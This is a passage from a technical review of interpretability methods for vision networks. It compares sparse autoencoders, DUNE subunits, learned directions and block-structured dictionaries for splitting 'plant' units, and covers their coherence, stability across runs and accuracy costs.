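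Neither study describes a foliage feature, which may be partly because of how Bozoukov and Gorton chose their training data. Both favoured large activations because most of the others came from backgrounds, and Bozoukov took the ten longest activation vectors from each photograph. Foliage in ImageNet is very often background, so the autoencoders may have been trained on relatively little of it. A search for plant features in mixed4b should sample positions evenly or deliberately include some that show leaves.

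### Are the new features easier to understand?

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared units with learned directions in ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The directions came from the matrix factorisation used in CRAFT instead of an autoencoder. In three versions of the two-photograph task, with 481 participants in all, people consistently did better with the learned directions, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers.

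The experiments also measured how closely each direction d matched a single unit in a layer of p units:

H = (√p − Σ|d_i| / ‖d‖) / (√p − 1)

H is 1 if the direction uses only one unit and 0 if it uses all of them equally. In a layer of four units, a direction that uses two of them equally scores about 0.59. Directions were spread over more units in ResNet-50 than in VGG-16. ResNet-50 was easier to interpret than VGG-16, but only when people saw learned directions instead of units.

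These results don't show that the network uses the directions as separate features. For each unit, Colin and colleagues learned ten directions from the 300 photographs that activated it most and kept the one that was most often the strongest. Photographs in a narrower selection will tend to look more alike. If a plant unit responds to lawns, hedges and forests, photographs of lawns alone will be easier to match, whether or not the network uses the difference between them.

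*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and dataset. A captioning model described each square of a 4×4 grid over every image. A language model used the captions to guess what an autoencoder feature represented, then predicted how strongly the feature would respond to each square of other images. The autoencoders explained 89% to 99% of the variation in the activations, but the average correlation between predicted and actual responses ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, so accurate reconstruction did not guarantee features that were easy to describe.

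In a small study of two features, most of the 16 participants recognised one as branches and the other as water. On average, their predictions correlated with the actual responses at 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. So people can recognise at least some plant features, and the low scores elsewhere may also be partly due to poor captions. More worryingly, Chiaburu and colleagues found that the two measures designed to capture interpretability directly were uncorrelated.

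Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with autoencoders on the final layer of DINOv2. The table shows two of their measures of how meaningful a unit or feature is, both as percentages. Coherence is how similar the images that most activate the unit or feature are to each other. Predictability is how well one concept name predicts the unit or feature's responses to new images.

| Representation | Coherence | Predictability | Classification accuracy |
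|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| Matching-pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

DUNE scored highest on both measures and lost no accuracy. Dividing each unit's weights at random did much worse, so the improvement wasn't just due to having more units. But when three vision-language models judged which sets of images looked more coherent, a form of matrix factorisation won 78% of its comparisons, while DUNE won 67%. Predictability remained low for every method, which suggests that one concept name rarely describes the whole range of a feature's responses.

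Bağcı and colleagues also used the subunits to change the output of a captioning model. Suppressing the subunits that most supported a particular object, such as a cake, removed that object from the captions and preserved more of the rest of the scene than suppressing original units or autoencoder features did. This is evidence that the subunits separate things that later layers treat differently, at least for common objects.

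### Separate features or one continuous range?

Autoencoders may split a continuous concept into separate pieces. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) returns to the curve detectors in InceptionV1 with a method that groups directions into blocks. Each block has several coordinates, z_g, and the method keeps the blocks with the largest lengths, ‖z_g‖. The length measures how strongly a concept is present, and the coordinates describe which version of it is present.

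A single block responded to curves of every orientation, whereas each unit or autoencoder feature had covered only some orientations. The researchers gave the block 16 dimensions. As a curve turned through a full circle, three simple repeating patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in the block's response. The researchers conclude that the large number of curve features is an artefact of the autoencoder, not a property of the network.

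That conclusion seems too strong. The network does have separate curve units, and a later unit that detects circles has to distinguish a curve that bends left from one that bends right. A better conclusion is that the differences in orientation are real even though the boundaries between neighbouring curve features are arbitrary.

Fel and colleagues found a similar range for plants in DINOv3. One block covered both cabbage and cauliflower, and images optimised for points along the block changed smoothly from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets. Blocks in this network used two to four dimensions on average, even when they had room for 16.

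On artificial data, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each known feature, compared with about 53% for a TopK autoencoder. This test favoured blocks because the researchers had built the data from sums of low-dimensional shapes, which exactly matches the assumption behind the method. Blocks also gave a more compact description of DINOv3's real activations, which is more persuasive evidence.

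### Leaf, grass and tree

Suppose a researcher divides a "plant" unit into features for leaves, grass and trees. Each method could produce this result for reasons that have little to do with the network. Probes would find the three categories because the researcher supplied them. K-means would return three groups if the researcher asked for three. An autoencoder could place two features or twenty along the same range, depending on its size and penalty.

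The sparsity penalty in the loss encourages a larger dictionary to add features for intermediate versions of a concept. Suppose sharp foliage has the direction (1, 0), blurred foliage (0, 1) and slightly blurred foliage (0.71, 0.71). Representing slightly blurred foliage as a mixture of the other two gives a penalty of about 1.41, while giving it its own feature reduces the penalty to 1. A larger dictionary has room for this extra feature, and then for others between it and its neighbours.

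DUNE can find only distinctions that appear in the photographs it receives. If most grass photographs are wide views and most leaf photographs are close-ups, a division between "grass" and "leaf" might really be a division by distance from the camera. "Leaf" and "tree" are especially hard to separate because a tree's crown consists of leaves.

DUNE provides evidence about the network because it groups responses by their causes in the previous layer. If lawns and hedges activate the plant unit through different earlier units, the network has distinguished them at that point. But the plant unit's function may be to combine them. Suppose a lawn gives the grass subunit a value of 3 and the leaf subunit 0, and a hedge does the reverse. The original unit has a value of 3 in both cases, so the division into subunits would describe a distinction that later layers can't recover from this unit.

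Other units in the same layer might preserve the distinction. To find out, a researcher could compare how the two features affect the next layer. If W contains the next layer's weights, and d_leaf and d_grass are the features' encoding directions, scaled to equal strength, the difference in their effects before the rectifier is

W · (d_leaf − d_grass)

If the difference between the effects of leaves and grass on the next layer is close to zero, that layer does not distinguish them. If the difference is large, the researcher can trace it to the logits. In InceptionV1, for example, grass might raise the "lawn mower" logit while leaves raise the "green lizard" logit. The test should use new photographs and compare the result with those from random divisions of the plant unit.

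The answer probably varies with the training task. In an AlexNet trained on Places, conv5 has six units that people labelled "tree" and five they labelled "grass", although nobody assigned the units to these concepts. In the rotation experiment, random combinations of units matched human-labelled concepts much less often than single units did. Classifying ImageNet images depends less on telling forests from fields, so the foliage features of a network trained on ImageNet might instead differ in blur, scale or the animals that usually appear with them.

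### Can sparse autoencoders be trusted?

The most serious objection is that features can change from one training run to the next, in both vision networks and language models. Bağcı and colleagues trained each kind three times on DINOv2 from different random starting weights, then paired the most similar directions from each run. An average similarity of 100% would mean the runs found the same directions.

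| Method | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 13% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 51% |
| Matching-pursuit autoencoder | 78% |
| TopK autoencoder | 81% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 87% |
| DUNE | 92% |

A "grass" feature that appears in one run but not the next is weak evidence that the network has a grass feature. Some features found in only one run may still be real, because a layer may contain more features than any one dictionary can hold, but this doesn't help a researcher decide which ones to believe. Keeping only features that recur in several runs would be a reasonable safeguard.

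Instability depends heavily on the autoencoder's design. The archetypal autoencoder, which builds its directions from real activation vectors, was far more stable than the standard one. DUNE's result isn't directly comparable because DUNE has no random starting weights. Its three runs used identical inputs and tested only whether the clustering gave consistent results.

Dictionary size is a separate problem, because even a perfectly stable autoencoder could divide foliage differently if it had twice as many features. Matryoshka autoencoders address this by training nested dictionaries of several sizes together, which helps keep general features alongside specific ones. Blocks are another solution, since one block can hold a whole range of foliage, but the researcher still has to choose their size and number.

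Autoencoders also leave out part of the activations, which can reduce accuracy. In the DINOv2 comparison, most lowered it by one to seven percentage points. One design, JumpReLU, reconstructed the activations almost perfectly and kept nearly all the accuracy, but its features were less coherent than the original units. Colin and colleagues preferred non-negative matrix factorisation because autoencoders can learn directions with negative values, which rectified activations can never match.

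Finally, the loss favours accurate reconstruction but does not account for what later layers do with the activations. A large difference between sharp and blurred leaves could get its own feature even if it had no effect on the network's output. Doumanoglou and colleagues address this by including the later layers in the search. Their method learns directions for which the network's prediction is uncertain when the features' presence is ambiguous. They report that it often found more interpretable directions than principal component analysis or matrix factorisation.
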